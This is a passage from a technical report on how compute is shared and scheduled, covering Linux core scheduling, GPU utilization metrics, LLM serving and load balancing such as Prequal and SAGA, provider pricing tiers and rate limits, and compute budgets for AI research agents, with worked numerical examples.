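Suppose a task runs nonstop on that core with a capacity of 280, and its load starts at zero. It becomes a misfit when its load reaches 80% of 280, or 224. By the formula, this would take 11.4 milliseconds on the largest core. On the smaller one, the clock runs at 280/1,024, or 27%, of normal speed, so it takes about 42 milliseconds. By then the task has done only as much work as the largest core could have done in 11.4 milliseconds, and it must still wait for Linux to balance the load.

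Linux developers disagree about how to shorten this delay. Yousef's *Remove magic hardcoded margin in fits_capacity()* (2026) describes tasks that get stuck on slow cores for tens of milliseconds, and proposes replacing the 80% rule with a limit based on how far a task's load could rise before the next check. In reply, Guittot (2026) calculated that the limit for the core in the example would be 268. A task running nonstop would need about 51 milliseconds to reach that load by the formula, longer than under the old rule. Yousef answered that other parts of the proposal would make the load of selected tasks rise as fast on a slow core as on the largest one. The remaining tasks would keep the slow rise, which saves power.

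### What "GPU utilization" measures

The most common measure of load on an AI chip, "GPU utilization", is crude. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of a sample period during which at least one kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) was running. The sample period is between a sixth of a second and one second. An H100 typically has 132 processing units called multiprocessors, so a program that keeps just one of them busy gives a reading of 100% even if the other 131 are idle.

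Most GPU schedulers use some measure of utilization to decide which jobs can share a chip, according to *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025). A scheduler that relied on the common reading would treat that nearly empty chip as full, and would rate its job as heavier than one that fills the whole chip half the time. A high reading may also come from programs that are stalled, waiting for memory or synchronizing with other chips, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out.

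Counters inside the chip give more detail. One, called SM activity in NVIDIA's *Profiling*, measures the fraction of time that a multiprocessor had work loaded, averaged over all the multiprocessors. A program that uses only one multiprocessor would score under 1%. But a multiprocessor waiting for data still counts as active, so NVIDIA treats a score of 80% as necessary but not sufficient for effective use. A score below 50% probably means the job is using the chip inefficiently.

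Another counter measures how busy the tensor cores are, the circuits that multiply matrices and do nearly all of a model's arithmetic. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors are using their tensor cores all the time, or that all of them are using theirs a fifth of the time. In the first case a second job could run on the other multiprocessors, but in the second it would have to run when the tensor cores are idle.

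### The fraction of peak arithmetic

Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the rate at which a chip does the arithmetic a model requires, divided by the chip's maximum rate. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, found that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged an MFU of about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU, because engineers have to add the calculation to each training program.

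Some of the reported figures were also wrong. Hardware counters showed an MFU of 26% for a job on 288 GPUs, but its reported MFU was 54%, which seemed to place it among the best in the fleet. The training software had counted about three times as much arithmetic as the model needed because it assumed that part of the model worked with lists of 2,048 numbers instead of 512.

Pedersen and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how much of its peak performance a chip is achieving without any knowledge of the model. They multiply the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the chip's current clock speed, then divide by its maximum clock speed. If the tensor cores are active in 40% of cycles and the clock runs at 1,500 megahertz out of a possible 1,830, the estimate is about 33% of peak.

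Across 608 training jobs, the correlation between this estimate and the reported MFU was 0.53. It rose to 0.78 when the 82 jobs affected by counting errors were excluded. That is good enough to find a badly performing job, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single one. The estimate is slightly too high for most matrix operations because the hardware works on fixed-size blocks and fills the unused parts with zeros.

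Even a rough estimate can help developers save a lot of compute. One team training a robot model on 256 H100s noticed that its estimate was lower than expected. Someone had left on a debugging option that made the machines run extra checks every time the GPUs exchanged results. When the team removed it, the estimate rose 2.5-fold.

However, utilization, measured as a percentage of peak speed, can rise without the chips doing more work. During a training run on 6,144 GPUs, engineers sometimes switched from a mix of number formats to 16-bit numbers only. The chips did about as much arithmetic per second as before, but their utilization rose because their peak speed is lower with 16-bit numbers.

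### Load when serving language models

Chip activity is an even poorer guide when a language model is answering requests. The model first processes the prompt, many tokens at once, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, measured how close an H100's multiprocessors came to their maximum throughput in each stage. For one of the model's matrix operations, the reading was 97% when the model processed a whole prompt, but 9% when the results for nearly all of that prompt were already stored, which left the chip with much less work to do.

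While the model was writing answers, the reading for its main matrix operations averaged 9.4% with one to eight requests at a time. The H100 processes these matrices in blocks of at least 64 rows, and each request fills one row at this stage, so eight requests fill an eighth of a block. With 32 requests, the reading for one model was about 72%. A scheduler might treat that chip as nearly full, although half the rows were empty and could have held another 32 requests.

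Whether the chip could accept those requests depends on its memory. As a model works, it stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. This store is called the key-value cache. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the study, has 64 layers, and each layer stores eight pairs of lists of 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that comes to

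64 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes,

or 256 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 16,384 tokens takes up about 4.3 gigabytes. The model's weights take about 64 of the 94 gigabytes on the H100 that Siavashi and colleagues used, so the remaining 30 could hold six such conversations at most. In practice, Siavashi and colleagues could run no more than four, because the chip also needs memory for other purposes. A chip can therefore have no room for another conversation while its activity reading is around 10%.

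The exact figures apply to one chip and to models small enough to fit on it. A developer that spreads a larger model over many chips would get different figures, but would still have to fit the cache into the memory not used by the weights.

The number of waiting requests shows differences in load that a utilization percentage cannot, because the percentage stops at 100. If two copies of a model are both fully busy, but one has an empty queue and the other has 50 requests waiting, the next request should go to the first.

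The number of tokens still to be produced indicates how soon a copy of the model will have room. Suppose two copies are each answering ten requests, and each adds a token to every answer every 20 milliseconds. If the first copy's answers each need 50 more tokens and the second's each need 2,000, the first will finish in one second and the second in 40 seconds. Both have the same number of requests, and their chip activity could be the same too. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so the software has to estimate it from similar requests or from a length limit.

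### Why high load is expensive

Waiting time rises slowly at first as load increases, then very fast. The simplest model of a queue has one machine that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and processing times vary randomly around an average S. The load, ρ = λS, is the fraction of time the machine is busy.

Let T be the average time from a request's arrival to its completion. If λ requests arrive every second and each stays for T seconds, there are on average λT requests at the machine. A new request therefore finds λT requests ahead of it and waits S for each one. (In this model, the request that is already running also has S left on average, because the time it has run so far gives no information about how much longer it will take.) Adding the new request's own processing time gives

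T = S + λT·S = S + ρT, and so T = S/(1 − ρ).

A request takes twice its processing time to complete at 50% load, 5 times at 80%, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. Raising load from 80% to 95% lets the machine complete 19% more work but makes requests take four times as long. Errors in measuring load also matter more at high load. If a scheduler measures load as 90% when it is actually 95%, requests will take twice as long as predicted.

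Real systems usually have shorter waits than this model predicts. If every request takes exactly the same time to process, the total time falls to 3 times the processing time at 80% load and 10.5 times at 95%. Requests also wait less when several machines share a queue, because a request waits only when all of them are busy. A chip that serves a language model can also reduce the wait by handling many requests together. But waiting times still climb steeply as load approaches 100%.

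A research cluster can run much closer to full than a service for customers can. Ai2's 98% occupancy is acceptable because researchers can leave experiments in a queue overnight. Chatbot users won't wait that long for a reply, so a developer serving them has to leave some chips partly idle.

### Stale readings and the better of two machines

A service with many machines has many load balancers, the programs that choose a machine for each request. If they all send requests to the machine with the lowest load reading, they can overload it before the reading changes, a problem known as herding.

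Suppose 5,600 requests a second arrive at 100 machines, and the load balancers get new readings every half second. Between readings, 2,800 requests arrive. If every balancer picks the machine that was least loaded at the last reading, that machine gets all 2,800 requests, instead of the 28 it would get from an even split.

A simple remedy is to pick two machines at random for each request and send it to the less busy one. The emptiest machine is in only 2% of possible pairs, so it gets about 56 of the 2,800 requests no matter how old the load reading is. That is twice its even share, while the busiest machine gets none.

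With fresh readings, this method also shortens queues far more than one might expect. Let s_k be the fraction of machines that have at least k requests. A new request can become the kth or later in line only if both of the chosen machines already have at least k − 1, which has a probability of s_(k−1)². In a large group of machines with stable queues, requests join these positions as fast as they leave them, so

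s_k = ρ · s_(k−1)².

If the balancer picked one machine at random, the formula would be s_k = ρ · s_(k−1), without the square. At 90% load, 59% of machines would then have five or more requests. Sending each request to the less loaded of two randomly picked machines cuts that to 4%. The table shows the average time to complete a request, as a multiple of the processing time.

| Load | One random machine | Better of two |
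|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.4 |

### Google's Prequal

Google uses a version of this idea, called Prequal, in YouTube and more than 20 other services, some of which serve machine-learning models. *Load is not what you should balance* (Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) explains why Prequal replaced a system that tried to give every copy of a service the same processor load.

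In one example, a service has 100 copies, each allocated 40% of the machine it runs on. Other programs use the remaining 60% on two machines, while the other 98 have spare capacity. If demand briefly rises to 44% of each machine, 98 copies can use the extra 4%, but the two on the full machines slow down. About 2% of requests may then be late, even though the load is perfectly balanced across the copies.

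Averaging processor load over a minute also hid these surges. For YouTube's homepage service, one-minute averages always stayed within the limit, but one-second averages often exceeded it at busy times, sometimes reaching more than twice the limit.

Prequal's balancers send small queries, called probes, to a few random copies of the service. Each copy replies with the number of requests it is handling and an estimate of how long a new request would take, based on recent requests that arrived when it was about equally busy. The balancer usually keeps up to 16 recent replies so that it can assign a request without waiting for new replies.

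The balancer first sets aside copies that have unusually many requests in progress, for example more than three quarters of the other copies have. Among the rest, it picks the one with the shortest expected time. Suppose the limit is ten requests and three copies have replied:

| Copy | Requests in progress | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 90 ms |
| B | 6 | 60 ms |
| C | 14 | 40 ms |

The balancer picks B. C has been fast recently, but its 14 unfinished requests are likely to slow it down. If all three were over the limit, the balancer would pick the one with the fewest requests.

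In a test where half the copies were twice as slow as the others, balancers did better using both the number of requests and the expected time than using either alone. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 142 milliseconds with the best combination, compared with 162 when balancers used only the number of requests and 178 when they used only the expected time.

Prequal also discards old replies and, at regular intervals, the worst one. Otherwise the balancer would use up the good replies until only those from busy copies remained. Broken copies must be handled separately, because a copy that instantly returns errors looks fast and idle and would receive more and more requests.

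When YouTube's homepage service switched to Prequal, the number of requests in progress on its busiest copies fell from about 225 to 50. The slowest requests took 40–50% less time, and errors caused by uneven load almost disappeared. This was a before-and-after comparison on live traffic, but the change was large and came right after the switch.

Wydrowski and colleagues also compared the two systems on 100 test servers as they raised the load. The table shows the time within which 99.9% of requests finished. Requests failed if they took longer than five seconds.

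| Load, relative to what the service was entitled to | Equal processor load | Prequal |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 325 ms | 325 ms |
| 103% | 5 seconds | about 325 ms |
| 127% | 5 seconds | about 350 ms |
| 174% | 5 seconds | about 700 ms |

The old system kept processor load much more even throughout the test, but at the highest load more than a quarter of its requests failed, while none failed under Prequal. Prequal did better because it found the machines where other programs had left processor time unused.

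That advantage may be smaller on AI chips, because a large model usually has its chips to itself, so there is less unused time to find. The test requests were also short and simple. Prequal counts every request in progress equally, but one language model request may have 50 tokens left to generate and another 2,000.

One feature of Prequal seems well suited to language models. In part of YouTube, a copy that already has the data for a request in memory can report a tenth of its real load, which makes Prequal more likely to send it the request. A copy of a language model that already holds a conversation's key-value cache could do the same, so that the earlier part of the conversation wouldn't have to be processed again.

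## How requests and model instances share the chips that serve them

A load balancer assigns each request to a copy of the model, which usually processes many other requests at the same time. The provider, the company that runs the model for customers, also has to decide which requests to accept, how long each may wait, and how many copies of each model to keep loaded.

### One request from arrival to release

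Suppose a customer's program sends a 2,000-token prompt and gets back a 500-token answer. The server first checks the customer's usage limits and rejects the request if the customer has exceeded them. Otherwise, a load balancer sends it to a copy of the model, preferably one that already has part of the conversation in its key-value cache.

That copy processes the whole prompt, filling the cache, and then writes the answer token by token. At each step it produces the next token for many requests at once, in a group called a batch.

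Early systems kept the same batch until every answer in it was complete. If four answers need 50, 100, 200 and 1,000 tokens, the batch runs for 1,000 steps and could produce 4,000 tokens but produces only 1,350. With continuous batching, a request leaves the batch as soon as its answer is complete, and a waiting request takes its place before the next step.

Memory limits batch size because each request's cache grows with every token. A server that set aside room for the longest possible conversation would waste most of it, so vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, allocates memory in small blocks as each conversation grows. An H100 running Qwen3-32B with room for six 16,384-token conversations could in principle hold about 45 requests the size of the one in this example.

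When the answer is complete, the server releases the blocks or keeps them for a while in case the user continues the conversation. If memory runs out before then, the server has to pause a request. It can discard the request's cache and process the text again later, or copy the cache to the machine's ordinary memory. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) calculates that copying a 10.7-gigabyte cache out and back takes about 0.86 seconds on a server with A100s, and roughly twice that when other traffic uses the same connection.

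### Why long requests hold up short ones

Suppose a chip can process 10,000 prompt tokens a second and is writing answers for 30 users when a 100,000-token prompt arrives. If the chip processes the prompt without a break, all 30 answers freeze for ten seconds. The server can instead split the prompt into pieces of 1,000 tokens and write one token for each user between pieces. Each pause then lasts a tenth of a second. If each round of new tokens takes 20 milliseconds, the chip finishes processing the long prompt two seconds later than it would without breaks.

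Some providers process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. Processing a new prompt then never interrupts an answer in progress, but the cache built from each prompt has to be sent over the network from the first group to the second. One group may also sit idle when customers send unusually long prompts or ask for unusually long answers.

A long answer takes up memory until it finishes. If requests start strictly in order of arrival, one that needs a lot of memory can wait at the front of the queue while there is room for several short ones behind it. Starting the short ones first works like backfilling on a training cluster and has the same weakness, because it relies on an estimate of each answer's length. The server must also limit how often other requests can start ahead of a large one, which might otherwise never start.

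The server can correct a bad guess by pausing a long answer or moving it to another copy of the model. Llumnix, a system that makes such moves, transfers the cache while the answer is still being generated, so the user notices almost nothing. In tests by Guo and colleagues, a move took 230 milliseconds on average and at least 890 milliseconds in the slowest 5%.

### How providers sell priority

A provider needs spare chips for busy periods, and in quiet periods it can fill them with work that nobody is waiting for. It finds out which work can wait by offering service tiers at different prices. Google added two tiers in April 2026, and Loher and Harrirou (2026) explained in *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* that developers of AI agents have high-volume background work.

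The table compares the tiers as of late 2026, based on OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and a comparison by Google. Prices are multiples of each provider's standard price.

| Provider | Tier | Price | Speed or waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ultrafast | 3× for GPT-6.2 models, 6× from March 2027 | faster than Fast mode |
| OpenAI | Fast mode | 2× | up to 2.5 times standard speed |
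| OpenAI | Background | 0.7× or 0.6× | within 2 or 8 hours |
| OpenAI | Batch | 0.5× | no immediate reply |
| Anthropic | Fast mode | 2× | up to 2.5 times as many output tokens a second |
| Anthropic | Batch | 0.5× | no immediate reply |
| Google | Priority | 1.75× to 2× | seconds |
| Google | Standard | 1× | seconds to minutes |
| Google | Flex | 0.5× | target of 1 to 15 minutes |
| Google | Batch | 0.5× | up to 24 hours |

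OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens at standard rates. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $120 on Ultrafast and $20 in a batch, for customers who can wait overnight.

Google enforces its tiers much as its cluster manager Borg enforces priority bands. Priority requests go into the most important queue, and no other tier can preempt them. Flex requests run on spare capacity, and Google may stop them when standard traffic rises. Google recommends Flex for agents in which each call depends on the previous one, because the program gets each answer directly instead of collecting a batch of results later. *Flex processing* describes OpenAI's similar tier, also named Flex, as slower and occasionally unavailable. OpenAI is winding it down and not adding it to new models.

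Faster output probably costs more because it requires smaller batches. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the fast tier runs the same model in a faster configuration, which Anthropic doesn't disclose. If a chip could generate either 64 answers at once at 40 tokens a second each, or 12 at 100 tokens a second each, it would produce 2,560 tokens a second in the first case and 1,200 in the second. Even at double the price per token, the provider would earn slightly less from the faster option.

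Providers differ in how they handle fast traffic above a customer's limit. Google's default limit for Priority is 0.3 times the standard limit, and *Priority inference* explains that Google serves the excess at standard speed and price. Anthropic returns an error, so the customer's program must either wait or try again at standard speed.

OpenAI also downgrades requests, but its *Fast mode FAQ* says this happens only when Fast mode is already running badly and the customer's traffic is growing too quickly. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI's *Fast mode* advises customers who send over a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half, which gives OpenAI time to move other work or load more copies of the model.

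Few of these tiers come with a firm guarantee. OpenAI offers no latency guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode, although some enterprise customers can get credits when older models miss their targets. Anthropic used to sell a Priority Tier, in which a customer committed to a number of tokens a minute on one model for up to a year. Anthropic's *Service tiers* gives the tier's target as 99.5% uptime, which allows about 3.6 hours of failures a month. Many of Anthropic's newer models don't support the tier. Promising capacity on one model for a year is risky when chips are scarce and new models arrive every few weeks, so charging for speed request by request may suit Anthropic better.

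### Usage caps and peak hours

Prices alone don't keep demand below capacity, because one customer's program can send millions of tokens within seconds. Providers therefore also cap usage. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets these caps for developers:

| Customer level | Monthly spending | Opus 5.5 input tokens a minute | Opus 5.5 output tokens a minute | Batch requests in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
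| Start | $500 | 2 million | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 5 million | 1 million | 300,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 10 million | 2 million | 500,000 |

For steady work, the monthly spending cap matters much more than the per-minute caps. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a Start customer using the full per-minute allowance spends $16 a minute and reaches the monthly cap in 31 minutes. A Scale customer spends $80 a minute and reaches it in under two days. The per-minute caps mainly prevent sudden bursts. Anthropic enforces them with a "token bucket", an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. With a cap of 2 million tokens a minute, the bucket refills by about 33,000 tokens every second.

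Input tokens that the server reads from its cache don't count toward the cap on input tokens. If 80% of a customer's input is in the cache, a cap of 2 million tokens allows 10 million in total, most of which need little new work from the chips. Anthropic's more expensive Fable models have lower caps, starting at 500,000 input tokens a minute. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that customers can reach any of these caps.

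Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so providers can't get them to wait by charging more at busy times. From March 13 to 28, 2026, Anthropic instead doubled the five-hour usage allowance for most subscribers and free users, except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The excluded hours cover the morning in America and the afternoon in much of Europe.

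Before the promotion ended, Anthropic also made the five-hour allowance run out faster during the same peak hours. It left weekly limits unchanged, so the rule moved usage to other hours without reducing what a subscriber could use in a week. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* reported that the news came from an engineer's post on X, not a formal announcement. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the engineer estimated that about 7% of all users, but only about 2% of those on the most expensive plan, would reach limits they wouldn't have reached before.

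In May, after leasing SpaceX's chips, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding product, Claude Code, and stopped reducing them at peak hours for paying individual subscribers. The peak-hour reduction had lasted less than two months, which suggests it was a temporary response to the shortage.

### Fairness by tokens served

A cap limits how much a customer can use, but it doesn't determine whose request is served next when several customers are within their caps. The three providers' documentation doesn't explain how they order requests of the same tier. Serving customers in turn can be unfair because one customer's request may need a hundred times as much work as another's.

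Ying Sheng, Shiyi Cao and colleagues proposed a rule for sharing a model server among users in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024). Their Virtual Token Counter keeps a running total of each user's tokens, counting each output token as, for example, two input tokens. Whenever the batch has room, the server takes the next request from the waiting user with the lowest total. It adds output tokens to the total as the model generates them, so the rule works without predicting the length of an answer.

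Suppose each of user A's requests has 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, and each of user B's has 400 input and 100 output tokens. A's requests cost 1,000 + 2 × 1,000 = 3,000 each, and B's cost 400 + 2 × 100 = 600. If the server took turns, A would get five times as much service as B. With the counter, and one request at a time for simplicity, the order is:

| Requests served | A's total | B's total |
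|---|---|---|
| One from A | 3,000 | 0 |
| Five from B | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One from A | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Five from B | 6,000 | 6,000 |

If B now leaves and A's total rises to 66,000, B could return with a claim to the next 100 requests. To prevent this, the server raises a returning user's total to the lowest total among waiting users, which here is A's. Slurm's fair-share formula instead rewards accounts for using little recently. That makes sense for researchers with a monthly share of a cluster, but a chatbot's users would notice if one returning customer blocked everyone else.

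Sheng and colleagues proved that under this rule, if two users always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive stays within a fixed limit, however long they compete. The limit depends on the largest prompt and on how many tokens fit in the chip's memory. The rule never leaves a chip idle to preserve fairness, so one user can have the whole chip when nobody else is waiting. The server can also favor paying customers by adding to their totals more slowly. But the rule counts each account as a separate user, so a customer who opens three accounts gets three shares unless the provider can link them.

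### How many copies of each model to keep loaded

If 40 requests arrive every second and each takes 15 seconds, 600 are in progress on average. If each copy of the model can process 32 at once, the provider needs 19 copies, or 24 to keep the average load below 80% of capacity.

A provider has to start loading a new copy of a model before the existing copies are full. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes 100 seconds to load at 10 gigabytes a second. Popular models therefore need some spare copies, each of which takes chips away from another model or from research.

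Models with few users are harder to serve efficiently, because even one copy occupies its chips all day. In Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace for AI models, 17.7% of the GPUs served models that received only 1.35% of the requests. *Aegaeon* (Yuxing Xiang, Xue Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy, a system of the same name that lets several models share a GPU.

Simpler systems also share GPUs, but they switch to another model only when the first has no requests in progress. Suppose requests for a model arrive at random, one every 30 seconds on average, and each takes 15 seconds. The chance that the model has at least one request in progress is 1 − e^(−15/30), or 39%. Of 100 such models, about 39 are active at any moment, so even perfect sharing of this kind puts only two or three models on each GPU.

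Aegaeon can switch models in the middle of an answer. If a user needs ten tokens a second and the GPU generates 50, one second of work produces five seconds of text. The server can show that text at a steady pace while the GPU runs other models. This helps only if switching is quick, so Xiang and colleagues reused the parts of the serving program that are slow to start and moved caches while other work continued. These changes cut the time lost to switching by 97%, and up to seven models could share a GPU.

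In a trial of more than three months in Alibaba's marketplace, sharing GPUs among dozens of models cut the number needed from 1,192 to 213, or by 82%. The models had up to 72 billion weights. The result applies to models that sit idle most of the time. A popular model already keeps its chips busy, so sharing them would save few chips. Developers of leading models may still benefit because they keep old versions available. Anthropic, for example, lists prices for more than a dozen models.

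### Choosing a model and a reasoning effort

A provider can also save compute by giving easy requests to a smaller model. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Claude Haiku 5.5 costs an eightieth as much as Claude Fable 5.2 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. These prices are only a rough guide to computing costs because they include profit margins that may differ between models.

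One method is to try the small model first and use the large one if the answer isn't good enough. Let s be the cost of the small model, L the cost of the large one, and p the fraction of requests that the small one handles well. The average cost is

s + (1 − p)L,

which is less than L if p > s/L. With Sol and Astra, and answers of equal length, Sol must succeed on more than a quarter of requests. If it succeeds on 70%, the average cost falls by 45%. But the provider needs a reliable way to recognize a bad answer, and users with hard questions have to wait for two models.

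A router avoids the second wait by choosing a model from the prompt alone. In this example, a router that always chose correctly would cut the cost by about 52%. But when a router sends a hard question to the small model, the user gets a worse answer and may not know why. A provider that is short of chips has an incentive to send too many requests to the small model. Developers can avoid this by naming a model in each request.

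A third choice is how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. At higher effort, the model generally writes more tokens, which the customer pays for. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, 2,000 tokens cost $0.10 and 40,000 cost $2.

As an output gets longer, its memory use can grow much faster than its price. With a 2,000-token prompt, a 2,000-token output keeps an average of 3,000 tokens in the cache for 2,000 steps, while a 40,000-token output keeps an average of 22,000 for 40,000 steps. The longer output therefore uses nearly 150 times as much memory, multiplied by time, for 20 times the output price. Some models compress their caches, which reduces the difference. But when memory is the bottleneck, lowering the effort on easy requests frees more capacity than you would estimate by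 counting tokens.

### Scheduling an agent's whole task

An agent may call a model dozens of times during one task. Between calls it uses tools, for example to run a program or open a web page, and adds the results to the conversation. Most serving programs treat each call as a separate request. While the agent is using a tool, its cache appears idle, so a server that needs memory may discard it. The server must process the whole conversation again at the next call.

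The waste grows quickly with the number of calls. If a task has 37 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, a server that discards the cache after every step processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on up to 37,000. The total is 703,000 tokens, compared with 37,000 if the server keeps the cache. Guo and colleagues found that coding agents served by a cluster of 32 A100s with an older version of vLLM spent 38% of their time waiting for the server to rebuild discarded caches.

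But keeping every cache would fill the chips' memory. With Llama 3 70B, the model in the study, the cache for a conversation of about 32,000 tokens takes up 10.7 gigabytes. Tools also vary widely in how long they take to finish. Half of all code runs took less than 180 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took 28 seconds or more.

Commercial providers let customers pay to keep a cache for longer. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. With Claude Fable 5.2, reprocessing a 100,000-token conversation costs $0.80, but reading it from the cache costs $0.02. The developer of an agent often knows which tools are slow, which helps them decide how long to keep the cache.

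SAGA, which Guo and colleagues published in May 2026, makes the decision automatically by scheduling an agent's whole task instead of single calls. It predicts the agent's next steps from the agent's software or from earlier tasks. When memory is short, it gives each cache a score of

0.3R + 0.5(1 − P) + 0.2S,

and discards the one with the highest score. R is the time since the cache was last in use and S is its size, both as a fraction of the maximum, and P is the predicted chance that the agent will need it again.

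Suppose one agent is waiting for a slow tool, with R = 0.3, P = 0.9 and S = 0.8. Another has just finished its task, with R = 0.1, P = 0 and S = 0.4. The waiting agent's score is 0.30 and the finished agent's is 0.61, so SAGA discards the finished agent's cache. A server that discarded the least recently used cache would wrongly remove the waiting agent's.

SAGA also limits how long it keeps each cache. The limit is long enough to cover 95% of past uses of the same tool, but never more than five minutes. SAGA shortens it when memory is scarce. The agent's next call goes to the copy of the model that has its cache, unless that copy is at least 80% loaded. If a copy runs out of work while another is overloaded, it takes over a waiting agent and its cache.

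Guo and colleagues tested SAGA on 64 A100s, four per copy of the model. The agents worked on 500 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark and 812 web browsing tasks from the WebArena benchmark. The table shows the average time to complete a task over ten runs.

| Serving system | Software repair | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, older version | 612 seconds | 178 seconds |
| vLLM, newer version with shared caches | 352 seconds | 127 seconds |
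| KVFlow, which also predicts an agent's steps | 298 seconds | 108 seconds |
| SAGA | 203 seconds | 82 seconds |

Against the newer version of vLLM, which is the fairer comparison, SAGA was 1.73 times as fast on software repair and 1.55 times as fast on web browsing. Sending an agent back to the model copy that held its cache helped most, and without this, software repair took 398 seconds.

In another test, ten customers with different amounts of work shared the cluster. SAGA gave priority to customers with the most work left relative to the time before their deadlines. Among customers with little work, 98.7% of tasks finished within 1.5 times the expected time, compared with 43.2% under vLLM. The test's customers couldn't change their behavior, but a real customer could gain priority under SAGA's formula by submitting more tasks or asking for earlier deadlines. The Virtual Token Counter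 wouldn't reward either tactic.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Guo and colleagues report the same average time for software repair, 203.4 seconds, and the same variation between runs, on 64 GPUs and on 32. Two separate experiments would be unlikely to match so closely. They also tested only one model. SAGA never filled more than about 75% of the chips' memory, so its rules for severe memory shortages were barely tested.

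SAGA finishes each task sooner but completes fewer tasks overall. On 32 GPUs it completed 8.7 tasks a minute, while a scheduler that ran as many tasks as possible in parallel completed 12.4, although each task took more than twice as long. A provider using SAGA would need about 43% more chips to match that rate. When chips are scarce, SAGA is therefore better suited to agents whose users are waiting than to agents that work overnight.

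## How AI agents' use of compute is budgeted

The rules for sharing a cluster among researchers work partly because a researcher who has to design, submit and check every experiment will rarely have more than a few running. An agent can do all of that work, and one researcher can leave twenty agents running overnight. Each agent can also start subagents to take over parts of its task, and any of them can request chips from the scheduler. If every agent starts four subagents, for three generations, a single instruction to one agent produces 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents.

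### The agent's compute and its experiments' compute

An agent's model runs on serving chips, as it would for a customer, and the agent's experiments run on accelerators allocated to research.

Agents' experiments can easily need more chips than the agents themselves. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 agents, half of which are generating text at any moment. If each copy of the model occupies eight chips and handles 32 agents at once, the agents need 16 copies, or 128 chips. If only 5% of the agents are each running an experiment on 64 chips, the experiments need 3,200 chips. Counting only tokens would miss most of this use, while counting only the scheduler's jobs would miss agents that generate a lot of text but run no jobs.

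The total cost of running several agents can still be small. In an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026, nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, running their own experiments and sharing results in a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The task was easier to leave to agents than most research because progress on it had a numerical score.

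Agents can often save experiment compute by using more inference, or save inference by running more experiments. For example, having several agents check an experiment's code before it runs uses more inference but may prevent a failed run. If only one kind of compute is limited, researchers will tend to overuse the other. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that OpenAI's staff face no limits on how much AI they use. But their experiments have to fit within the compute that research leaders assign to each project. Using inference freely to save experiment compute makes sense when experiment compute is scarcer, but researchers who never see a price for inference can't tell when it stops making sense.

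### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) valued researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. A November update with the same title added figures for October. The September row comes from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
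|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

OpenAI also measures how long agents run in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of work by one agent. Before June 2026, the research organization's agents together ran for less time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. Among Codex users in general, Johnston and colleagues found that a little over 10% ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

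According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the median user in the company's research department produced 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Growth this fast can't continue for long without taking compute from other work.

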